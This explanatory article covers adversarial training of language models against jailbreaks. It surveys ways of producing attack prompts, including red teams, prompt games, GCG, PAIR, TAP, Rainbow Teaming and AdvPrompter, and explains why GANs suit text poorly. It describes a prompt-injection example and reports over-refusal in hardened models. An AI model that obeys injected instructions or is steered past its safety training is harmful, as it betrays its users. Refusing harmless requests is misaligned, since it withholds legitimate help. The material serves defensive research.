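# Adversarial training of language models against malicious prompts, and the limits of GANs as a source of text attacks

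## What is adversarial training, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, then train it on those inputs with the correct response as the target. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers about a decade ago and have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Users can sometimes get these models to produce material they are supposed to refuse. How well adversarial training works on language models depends a good deal on where the attack prompts come from. One recurring suggestion is to generate them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model best known for making realistic images. This sounds like a more natural fit than it is, partly because both terms contain the word "adversarial".

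Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and uses these lists to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A user can only enter text that becomes tokens, but someone with the model's files can also change the embeddings to values that no token has, which affects how much computation adversarial training needs.

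A model trained only on web text will continue almost any text, including a dangerous request. Developers therefore add a shorter round of training, called safety fine-tuning, which rewards helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. This works in normal use, but *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that the resulting models remain highly vulnerable to prompts designed to get around this training.

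### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Suppose a school trains its homework assistant to give hints but refuse to give finished answers. A pupil who gets finished answers by claiming to be the teacher has jailbroken it.

A prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads for the user. For example, a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, but one message tells the assistant to write a poem about cats instead, and it does. The assistant's mistake is following the email's instructions instead of the user's. The user did nothing wrong, and the poem contains nothing forbidden.

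*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaks differently. It separates the route of an attack from its aim, and counts an injection as a jailbreak if it gets past an explicit safety policy. By this definition, the cat poem is not a jailbreak, but an email that led the assistant to write something prohibited would be. Distinguishing attacks by route is more useful for training, because the correct responses differ. A model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but it should respond to the doctored email with the summary the user asked for. A model that learned to refuse whenever it saw a stray instruction would be useless for reading mail. The adversarial training research discussed below is aimed at jailbreaks.

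### The min-max problem

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its correct label. The pairs $(x, y)$ come from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker adds to the input a change $\delta$ chosen from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets further from $y$.

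The inner part of the formula holds the model fixed and searches the permitted changes to the input for the one that gives the highest loss, as an attacker would. The outer part then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed input. After that the search has to start again, because the updated model probably has a different weak spot.

Under this formulation, if the loss is close to zero for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack works, including those nobody has thought of. On a real network, however, the inner search finds a bad input without proving that it is the worst, so it can't establish that the loss is low for every change. Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that the search comes close for images. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended at very similar losses, though they conceded that isolated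 worse points could still exist. Even on images, which the method was developed for, the protection was incomplete. Their best network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, but on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

Adversarial training was in use before this formula, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made it practical with a one-step version of the inner search. The method computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel in its own direction by the same small amount. These small changes add up inside the network because an image has so many pixels. Images altered in this way made a digit classifier err 89.4% of the time. After training in which new altered images were continually generated against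 the current version of the network, the error rate on such images fell to 17.9%.

In a control experiment, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. Those networks still erred on 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images, depending on the type of noise. So extra variety in the training data barely helped, and the benefit came from choosing inputs because the model failed on them. But the 17.9% error rate was measured on the same kind of attack that the network had trained on, and when the hardened network did make a mistake, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

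### What changes with text

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start from the same formula, with a prompt as $x$. One common choice for $\delta$ is a string of extra tokens at the end of the prompt. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and use the loss to check whether that helped, but can only swap a token for another or leave it alone. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the result as a combinatorial problem with "exponentially many solutions". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an ending of 20 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{20}$ possible endings, or about $10^{90}$. A real user can also rewrite the whole prompt, which allows even more attacks.

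Text also has no counterpart to the invisible change, since any reader can see a replaced word, and the replacement may change the sentence's meaning. This difference from images may matter less than it seems. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that image researchers insisted on small changes mainly to be sure of the right label, not to hide the changes. A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the researcher can label it without paying someone to look. He calls the small-change setting a toy game, good for basic research and irrelevant to most practical purposes. He prefers to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. This includes his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model could label only as "material".

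By that definition, a jailbreak is an adversarial example. With text, however, the original input's label doesn't automatically carry over to the altered one. Once an attacker has rewritten a prompt, the correct reply can't be inferred from the old prompt, so a person or an automated system has to examine the model's reply itself.

The goal of the training also changes. For classifiers, Hu and colleagues describe it as label invariance, meaning that the model should give the same answer to the altered input as to the original. For language models facing jailbreaks, they describe it as output safety, meaning that the model should not emit harmful content whatever the prompt. The attack does not have to preserve the prompt's meaning. This is a much broader goal, which covers a plain translation of a harmful request or the same request in the past tense. Both can still get past adversarially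 trained models.

For language models, $y$ in the formula is a safe reply, typically a refusal. The inner half, which represents the attacker, also changes. Xhonneux and colleagues note that attacks on language models usually steer the model towards one particular harmful reply, whereas the classic attack only pushes it away from the right answer. The inner and outer halves then no longer optimize exactly the same quantity. People still call this a min-max problem, and training still alternates between searching for attacks and repairing the model.

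### Three things called "adversarial"

Adversarial training uses inputs called adversarial examples to harden a model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models in which a generator learns to make samples that a discriminator cannot tell from real data. The terms share the word "adversarial" partly because of Ian Goodfellow, who says he coined "adversarial examples" and was the first author of the paper that introduced GANs.

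Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues note in *Generative Adversarial Nets* that GANs had sometimes been confused with adversarial examples, which are not a mechanism for training a generative model. Prominent researchers added to the confusion by using "adversarial training" and "GAN" interchangeably. KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016) quotes LeCun naming "adversarial training (also called GAN...)" as the most important recent breakthrough in deep learning. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes GANs as models that "generate adversarial examples" to fool the discriminator. This is defensible in a loose sense, since the generator is trained to fool another model, but the discriminator is there to help with training and isn't a model anyone wants to protect.

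Adversarial training and GAN training are easy to confuse because both pit a minimiser against a maximiser. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) formally distinguishes them by what the maximiser controls, which is the input in adversarial training and the discriminator's parameters in a GAN. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) likewise finds that all three share an adversarial idea but have different objectives.

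If a GAN is trained on a collection of old jailbreaks, its generator scores well when its output passes for an old jailbreak. The objective does not include the target model, the one the developer is trying to harden, so a prompt can score well even if it would not work on that model.

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) describes AdvGAN, a system for attacking image classifiers. Its generator trains on a realism term, a constraint that keeps the image close to the original, and a separate term for causing misclassification. AdvGAN shows that GANs can produce attacks, but this ability comes from the misclassification term, which an ordinary GAN does not have. The generator can also learn by making small adjustments to pixels, which is not possible with tokens.

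### Counting successes

An attack on a classifier can be scored by comparing the model's label with the true one. Scoring an attack on a language model requires a judge to decide whether the reply counts as harmful. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, but in research it is usually another model. Xhonneux and colleagues used a harmfulness classifier that earlier work had found to agree well with human judgement. Judges make mistakes and differ in strictness, so two papers with different judges may report different numbers for the same behaviour.

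The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. A low rate after training is weak evidence on its own, because current models refuse many harmful prompts without any extra defence. Mia and colleagues argue that the improvement over that starting point is what matters.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so it is also important to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 innocent requests, such as one for a story, in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests in a standard test. A model hardened by an earlier form of adversarial training often refused them. Previous tests had missed this because they measured the model's usefulness without its chat template, the formatting that surrounds a user's message in real use, and used the template only for the safety tests.

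A success rate also needs a unit, and the choice can change the picture completely. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and the attacker makes 50 attempts at each, 5,000 in all, of which 100 succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2%, which sounds like a solid defence. The success rate per request counts a request as lost if any of its 50 attempts worked, and the same 100 successes fit very different values of it:

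| How the 100 successes fall | Rate per attempt | Rate per request |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same two requests | 2% | 2% |
| By chance, each attempt having an independent 2% probability | 2% | about 64% |
| One on each request | 2% | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. An attacker who needs only one answer and has a few hours to keep trying faces the rate per request, and the 49 failures don't matter to them. Once they find an input that causes a mistake, they can keep sending it, as Goodfellow observed of attacks in general.

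## Where do the attack prompts used in training come from?

The inner half of the min-max formula is a search for the worst attack. Nobody can search every possible text, so developers collect attacks from people, ask other language models to write them, or run programs that look for weak spots. Some of these methods need only black-box access, which means sending the target model a prompt and reading the reply. Others also need the probabilities that the target gives to each token. The methods that need the most access use the model's files to calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output.

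| Source | What it optimises | Access to the target | Cost | Readability and variety | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teams and public games | Whatever the person wants, such as a forbidden answer or points | Black-box | High for paid testers, low for games | Readable, with many near-copies | Closest to real attacks, but slow to renew |
| A model asked to rewrite a request | Nothing, unless a filter removes failures | Black-box | Low | Readable, but the instructions limit variety | Plentiful but narrow |
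| Token search guided by gradients | The probability of a chosen harmful reply | Model files | Often 20 minutes or more per prompt | Often gibberish | Exposes real failures, too slowly for frequent use |
| Search loop with an attacker model | A judge's score for the reply | Usually black-box | Many queries, often hours per run | Readable, and varied if the program enforces it | Good within the categories it covers |
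| Trained attacker model | Average success, often with a readability term | Black-box or token probabilities | Hours of training, then seconds per prompt | Usually readable, but prone to repetition | Easy to produce in bulk, if variety holds up |

### People and public games

AI companies hire red teams to attack a model before its release, so that developers can fix the flaws they find. In *HarmBench*, a standard test of attacks and defences, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that this manual work scales poorly and cannot cover the full range of situations a model might encounter.

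Games collect far more prompts at little cost each. In Gandalf, players try to talk a language model into revealing a password. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) released 279,000 of their prompts, but many are near-duplicates because players often submit several versions of one idea. Keeping only the last prompt from each player at each level leaves 36,000.

In the game Tensor Trust, players defend an account with a written prompt and try to break into other players' accounts. The data released with *Tensor Trust* (2023) includes player identifiers and timestamps, so researchers can follow how a player changed approach after a failure, which they can't do with a list of successful jailbreaks. But players did not invent all the attacks independently. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) notes that the game showed players the full text of every attack on their own account, and that the designers expected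 players to reuse the successful ones.

Real attackers copy each other too, so some repetition is realistic. A bigger limitation for training against jailbreaks is that these players wanted a password or access to an account. Their tricks may also work in requests for dangerous material, but the game data can't show how often they do.

### Asking a model to write attacks

A language model can also write attacks when given suitable instructions. Many of these attacks will fail, so researchers test each one on the target model and keep those that work. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, tested this approach on a deliberately harmless problem, adding small numbers. An attacker model wrote a misleading passage, which the researchers inserted into an arithmetic question and kept if the target gave a wrong answer. Using arithmetic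 makes replies much easier to judge because anyone can check a sum.

Attacks succeeded on every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family did not appear more robust than smaller ones.

The researchers then used the successful passages to harden a PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They wrote several other kinds of attack by hand to test whether the protection extended beyond the attacks used in training. These almost always worked on the original model, and hardening weakened all but one of them. But a small change to the wording at the end of the prompt sometimes restored an attack or stopped one that had worked.

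Training sets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000 attacks of the same kind gave about the same accuracy on attacks held back for testing, probably because attacks written from the same instructions have a lot in common. Freeman and colleagues thought they would probably need much more varied attacks to protect against small changes of wording.

After about 1,000 training steps, hardening had also made the model much worse at copying short strings of characters and lowered its scores on several unrelated tasks. An unhardened model did almost as well as the hardened one when a second, stronger model revised its answers, but this required extra computation on every question. The models are old, but the study is still a clear example of how training on a large, repetitive set of attacks can give partial protection.

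### Searching token by token

A program with access to the target model's weights can search for an attack directly. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds text to the end of a harmful request and changes the tokens in that text to make a chosen compliant reply more probable. It uses gradients to select which replacements to try.

*AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) compared GCG with several alternatives. When GCG searched separately for each request, it succeeded on 99.1% of the requests with Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. A search took a little over 20 minutes on average. The endings were gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of about 92,000. AutoDAN, a related method that aims for readable text, took about as long and had a perplexity of 83 on the same model.

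A developer may not need to train against gibberish prompts, since a simple perplexity filter can block them. Freeman and colleagues also considered gradient-based attacks not typical of what ordinary users write, though often more powerful. But anyone can run GCG on a model whose files are public, and a filter outside the model doesn't help if the attacker can remove it.

The time each attack takes is a more serious problem for training. At 20 minutes each, 2,000 attacks would take about four weeks on one machine, and by then the developer would want to update the model and start again. Mazeika and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that avoided this delay by training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without searching for new attacks as the model changed.

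### Loops that learn from the replies

An attacker model can also revise its prompts after seeing how the target responds. Two standard methods are PAIR, which keeps refining a single prompt, and TAP, which explores several revisions as branches of a tree and drops the weak ones. Both work with black-box access and adapt to the request and the target. According to Mia and colleagues, such methods often need many queries or a lot of computation, and often transfer poorly to models with strong safety training.

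PAIR and TAP work on one harmful request at a time, searching for a prompt that makes the model comply. Training data has to cover many kinds of attack, and Rainbow Teaming searches for that variety directly. It keeps a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. An attacker model alters existing prompts to fill empty cells or replace the prompts in them with stronger ones.

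In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) changed Rainbow Teaming to keep every prompt whose score passes a threshold. Against the open model Ministral-8B, this produced about 10,400 unique prompts, compared with 100 from Rainbow Teaming. Both methods scored about 0.84 on a diversity measure based on how few words the prompts share. However, Dang and colleagues calculated their score on only the best prompt from each cell, because scoring the full set required too much computation, so the diversity of the other 10,000 or so prompts is unknown. The measure also doesn't distinguish a new strategy from an old one in different words.

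Paulus and colleagues point out that a search over the grid only covers the harms and styles that someone thought to include.

### AdvPrompter, a trained attacker

All the automated methods so far do some searching or testing for each new attack. Paulus and colleagues instead trained a language model, AdvPrompter, to write a suitable ending for any harmful request it receives. The training aims to make this loss small:

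$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y)=\ell_{\text{target}}(y\mid x,q)+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{base}}(q\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $q$ is the added ending and $y$ is a compliant reply. The first term is small when the target model assigns that reply a high probability. The second is small when an ordinary language model assigns the ending a high probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Minimizing the loss therefore favors attacks that are both effective and readable.

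The researchers could not simply adjust the generator by following gradients of this loss, because its output consists of separate tokens, an obstacle that GAN generators also face. They alternated between two steps:

1. With the generator held fixed, a search looks for endings with a lower loss than the ones it currently writes. The generator suggests tokens, and the target's probabilities help to show which are best.
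2. The researchers fine-tune the generator on the endings that the search found.

A better generator suggests better tokens, so the next search finds better endings. Early in training the endings were worse than AutoDAN's, but later they matched or beat them. The search needs only the target's token probabilities, not its gradients. Paulus and colleagues suggest that gradients are less useful here than one might expect, because they describe the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change.

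Training AdvPrompter against a model the size of Vicuna-7B took about 16 hours on two high-end graphics processors. It could then write an attack in one or two seconds, which the paper describes as roughly 800 times faster than earlier methods. Including training time, AdvPrompter becomes faster overall after about 50 prompts, assuming the earlier methods ran on similar hardware.

A single AdvPrompter attempt was much less reliable than a dedicated GCG search. Against Vicuna-7B, one attempt succeeded on 33.4% of new requests, and at least one of ten succeeded on 87.5%. These figures come from searching the responses for phrases typical of refusals. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered the ten-attempt figure to 72.8%. Against Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, ten attempts produced a success on only 7.7% of requests. This rose to 46.1% when AdvPrompter first trained on endings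 that worked against a different model.

To harden two targets, the researchers generated 2,000 attacks for each and fine-tuned it to answer them with refusals. They then attacked the hardened models with AdvPrompter, using requests outside its training set:

| Target | Requests lost to one attempt, before → after | Requests lost to any of six attempts, before → after | General knowledge score, before → after |
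|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 43.3% → 0.9% | 81.8% → 3.8% | 47.1 → 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7% → 0.0% | 93.3% → 1.9% | 59.4 → 59.1 |

These results somewhat overstate how well the hardened models resist attacks. The attacker had not changed since it wrote the training data. When the researchers trained it further against the hardened models, it became about a third as effective as it had been against the originals. That is still an improvement for the defense, but the attacker's success rate is far above the near-zero rates in the table. The default judge may also have overstated the hardened models' robustness, since they had just learned to produce the kind of phrases that it counts as refusals. The general knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which would not show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

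### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Many trained attackers learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each prompt that gets a harmful reply. The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a successful prompt gets the same reward whether it is new or a slight variation on an old one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* that most such methods concentrate on the prompts with the highest reward and may end up producing a single prompt. Adding a bonus for novelty did not reliably solve this in their tests, because some attackers still produced repetitive prompts and others wrote varied prompts that didn't work.

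Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety attacks lost in three runs that trained the attacker alongside its target. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same request. By the end, variety had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded had risen from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Part of the drop in variety occurred because the attacks became longer. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was about 30%.

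An attacker can lose variety even when its target isn't learning to block attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker against a target that never changed, and the attacker still lost half its variety within 12 updates. Late in training, between 80% and 92% of its attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded about 60% of the time and the rest about 47%, so the attacker had nearly abandoned a range of attacks that still worked almost half the time. A defender training on this attacker's output would see few of those attacks.

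This second study had only one run per condition, and a measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no comparable narrowing. The attacks apparently became more alike in their openings and general meaning, while the rest of the wording still varied.

Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce prompts in proportion to their reward. Suppose three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. An attacker that only maximises reward will settle on the first, but a GFlowNet should produce them about 36%, 32% and 32% of the time. In practice, the two parts of the reward were hard to balance. Too much weight on harmful replies led to prompts that exploited quirks of the judge, and too much weight on natural language led to harmless prompts. The researchers therefore collected the good prompts found during training and fine-tuned a fresh copy of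 the attacker on them, weighting them equally.

Later work suggests that variety is still hard to maintain. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and for collapsing onto a few outputs, problems that unreliable rewards make worse. Their version compares prompts in pairs to stabilize training and adds a safeguard against gibberish. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a diversity term helped in one setup but made training collapse in the configuration that had worked best without it, and the researchers could not explain why.

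### What useful training attacks need

Four properties matter for training: success against the current target, variety, resemblance to what real attackers do, and low cost.

The attacks have to work on the current version of the target model because it learns less from attacks it already resists, as Goodfellow's random-noise experiment showed for images. After each round of training, developers have to check again whether the attacks work, as AdvPrompter's partial recovery shows.

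The training covers more of the problem when the attack prompts are more varied. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse their more diverse attacks resisted attacks from other reinforcement-learning methods better than models trained on the attacks those methods generated. This is encouraging, but those methods were automated too, and a varied set of machine-written prompts may still leave out attacks that people write.

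Human-written prompts resemble real attacks more closely than prompts from other sources do, and a GAN trained on old jailbreaks would also optimise for this resemblance. Resemblance can conflict with attack success, since the most reliable search method in the AdvPrompter comparison produced text that hardly any user would type. Real attackers also change their methods, so prompts collected last year may be a poor guide to what they will try next.

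It helps if the search for attacks uses few resources, because developers have to repeat it as the model changes. A developer who can produce only one large batch ends up training on attacks found against an old version of the model. Trained attackers have the clearest advantage here, but a thousand prompts that all use the same trick may be little more useful than one.

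## Why are GANs hard to train on text?

Researchers have been trying to generate text with GANs since about 2016, but for most of that time standard language model training has produced better text. Most of the difficulty comes from text being made of discrete tokens. There is also an objection to what a GAN aims to produce, which would apply even if the training worked perfectly.

### The GAN game

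The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator looks at real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between them as:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real sample, $z$ is the random input, $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. Training the discriminator raises the total, and training the generator lowers it. If the discriminator gives every real sample 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the total is about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the total is about −1.39, which is the lowest value a generator can reach against the best possible discriminator.

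Training alternates between the two models. Early on, the discriminator rejects generated samples so easily that the formula gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same end point with stronger gradients.

For images, software computes this guidance by calculating how a slight change to each pixel would affect the discriminator's score, and then which changes to the generator's parameters would produce those pixel changes. Every step is smooth, so a small adjustment to the generator has a small, predictable effect on the score.

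### Where tokens break the path

A text generator produces a probability for each token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software draws a number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives A, one from 0.5 to 0.8 gives B, and anything higher gives C, so a draw of 0.63 gives B. If training raises A's probability to 0.501, the same draw still gives B, so the discriminator receives the same text and its score doesn't change.

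*RelGAN* (Nie, Narodytska and Patel, 2019) explains that picking a token is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient that reaches the generator is zero too. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in terms of the discriminator's gradient, which specifies a slight change to the output, although the vocabulary probably has no token that matches the changed output.

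A common way around this is to treat the discriminator's score as a reward. One pick is all or nothing, but the average score over many picks changes smoothly with the probabilities. Say the discriminator gives A a score of 0.2, B 0.4 and C 0.9. The expected score is then

$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.4+0.2\times0.9=0.40$$

The generator sets its probabilities through logits, which are raw numbers, one for each token, that a function called softmax converts into probabilities. The slope of the expected score with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average:

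- A: 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.10
- B: 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0
- C: 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = +0.10

Training should therefore make A less likely and C more likely, and leave B's logit unchanged. This is the policy gradient, and calculating it doesn't require differentiating through the pick.

It does require a score for every token, which is easy with three tokens and hopeless with tens of thousands at every position. In practice, the generator writes one token and training estimates the whole gradient from that token's score. The picked token's logit goes up by its score times one minus its probability, and every other logit goes down by the same score times its own probability:

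| Token picked | How often | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| B | 30% | −0.20 | +0.28 | −0.08 |
| C | 20% | −0.45 | −0.27 | +0.72 |
| Weighted average | | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The estimates are exactly right on average, but most individual ones are bad. Half raise A, the worst token, and 80% lower C, the best. The estimates for C have a standard deviation of about 0.31, three times the true value. Reducing it to a tenth of the true value would require averaging over nearly 1,000 picks.

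Training is even harder with whole sentences, because the discriminator in a basic text GAN gives one score to the finished text. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the generator's update uses that same score for all 20 choices, so a well-chosen third token gets a poor score if the sentence stops making sense at the fifteenth. Early in training, the generator may have nothing to learn from, since every sentence is obviously fake and scores close to zero.

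### SeqGAN: finishing the sentence many times

Yu and colleagues dealt with the single score by estimating a separate value for each token:

1. Train the generator on real text by raising the probability of each next token. This is maximum-likelihood training, the standard method for language models. Then train the discriminator to distinguish the generator's output from real text.
2. Let the generator write a sentence.
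3. At each token, stop and let a copy of the generator complete the sentence several times. The average of the discriminator's scores for these completions, called rollouts, is the value of that token.
4. Update the generator with the policy gradient, using these values as rewards.
5. After some updates, retrain the discriminator on fresh output and go back to step 2.

Yu and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player may accept a loss now for a better position later. A word that looks odd at first can still get a high value if it usually leads to a convincing sentence.

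Rollouts take a lot of computation. With 16 completions per token, a 20-token sentence needs about 300 completions before the generator can learn from it. The training signal is also still very noisy, because only the tokens that the generator happened to pick get a value. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) still lists sparse rewards and high variance among SeqGAN's difficulties. Nie and colleagues tried the plain policy gradient, without rollouts, in their own system, but the estimates were too noisy to improve the generator after its initial training.

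### RelGAN: blending the tokens

Nie and colleagues made the pick itself smooth, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax. It starts from a different but equivalent way of picking a token at random, which is to add a random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to each logit and take the largest total. The technique then replaces "take the largest" with a softmax:

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta\,(o+g)\big)$$

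Here $o$ is the list of logits, $g$ is the list of random numbers, and $\beta$ controls how close the result comes to a single choice. For the three tokens above, suitable logits are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. If the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the totals are −0.59, −0.30 and −1.41, so picking the token with the highest total would give B. With $\beta=1$, Gumbel-softmax gives a blend of 36% A, 48% B and 16% C. With $\beta=10$, it gives 5% A, 95% B and almost no C.

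The discriminator receives this blend as a weighted mixture of embeddings. A small change to the logits now changes the mixture slightly, so gradients can flow back as they do with pixels. But the mixture isn't text, so nobody could type it into a chatbot. In use, the generator has to pick real tokens, which means its training optimised a slightly different output from the one it produces.

de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, describe this as a choice between estimates that are correct on average but noisy, from the policy gradient, and estimates that are steadier but biased, from methods such as Gumbel-softmax. Raising $\beta$ reduces the mismatch, but the variance of the gradients grows with $\beta^2$. Nie and colleagues started training at $\beta=1$ and raised it gradually to a maximum of 100 or 1,000 on real text. The higher maximum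 produced more varied sentences and the lower one produced better sentences.

Crowd workers rated RelGAN's news sentences at 3.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for a model trained by maximum likelihood and 4.45 for real news. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of GAN training, because RelGAN's generator also had a more powerful design than the maximum-likelihood model. RelGAN still needed 150 passes of maximum-likelihood training before adversarial training.

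### Mode collapse

A generator can also score well by writing only a few kinds of sentence, a failure called mode collapse. The discriminator usually judges each sample separately, so the five-hundredth copy of a convincing sentence scores as well as the first. Retraining the discriminator eventually lowers that score, but the generator can then move to another narrow set of sentences.

Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem in the original GAN paper, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator that trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator turns many different random inputs into the same output. Nie and colleagues suggest that in text, the cause may be a generator too weak to represent all the variety in the data, or a discriminator whose feedback keeps the generator within a few types of sentence. They also note that the problem gets worse as sentences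 get longer.

Maximum-likelihood training has the opposite effect. The loss becomes very large when the model gives a real sentence almost no probability, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in the training data, and some of it ends up on nonsense. A developer who wants varied attacks would probably prefer this fault, since it is easier to throw out nonsense than to find out what a collapsed generator has omitted.

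### Measuring quality and diversity together

Early papers on text GANs often missed mode collapse because they measured only quality. They commonly used BLEU, which checks how many short word sequences in the generated text also occur in real text, so a generator that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score.

In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues showed how little such scores prove by changing a setting called temperature. The software divides the logits by the temperature before picking a token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. The text becomes more predictable and usually reads better, but is also more repetitive. At temperature zero, their model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

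They applied this to a test that Yu and colleagues had introduced, in which a small network with random parameters, the "oracle", stands in for real text. Researchers can calculate exactly how probable the oracle would find each generated sequence. In this table a lower score means more probable, and the figure for the oracle's own sequences comes from Nie and colleagues:

| Source of the sequences | Score |
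|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later GAN | 7.04 |
| The oracle itself | 5.75 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

SeqGAN scores better than the maximum-likelihood model at temperature 1, which was the original argument for it. But at a low enough temperature, the maximum-likelihood model scores better than every GAN in the table. It even scores better than the oracle's own output, which is possible only because the score ignores variety. At a temperature of 0.001, the model produces practically the same sequence over and over.

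Caccia and colleagues instead proposed a temperature sweep, in which they generate text from each model at many temperatures and plot quality against diversity as a curve. One model is clearly better than another if it offers higher quality at every level of diversity. On both the oracle test and a collection of news sentences, maximum-likelihood models beat the GANs across the whole range, though one GAN alternative roughly tied with them on the oracle test. On the news sentences, LeakGAN scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 for repetition, both based on sequences of up to five words. A maximum-likelihood model at temperature 0.8 did better on both, scoring 0.32 and 0.41.

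Caccia and colleagues tuned their GAN more thoroughly than the maximum-likelihood model they compared it with. They built it with the best published techniques and tried 300 combinations of settings, compared with 50 for the maximum-likelihood model. The most successful GANs had a lot of maximum-likelihood training first and then a very small learning rate during adversarial training, which suggests that they did well by changing as little as possible. The variety of the generated text dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

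Montahaei and colleagues reached a similar result with measures that combine quality and diversity in one number. On image captions, RankGAN had a better BLEU score than the maximum-likelihood model (0.376 against 0.334), but by one of the combined measures its captions were almost twice as far from real captions as the maximum-likelihood model's were.

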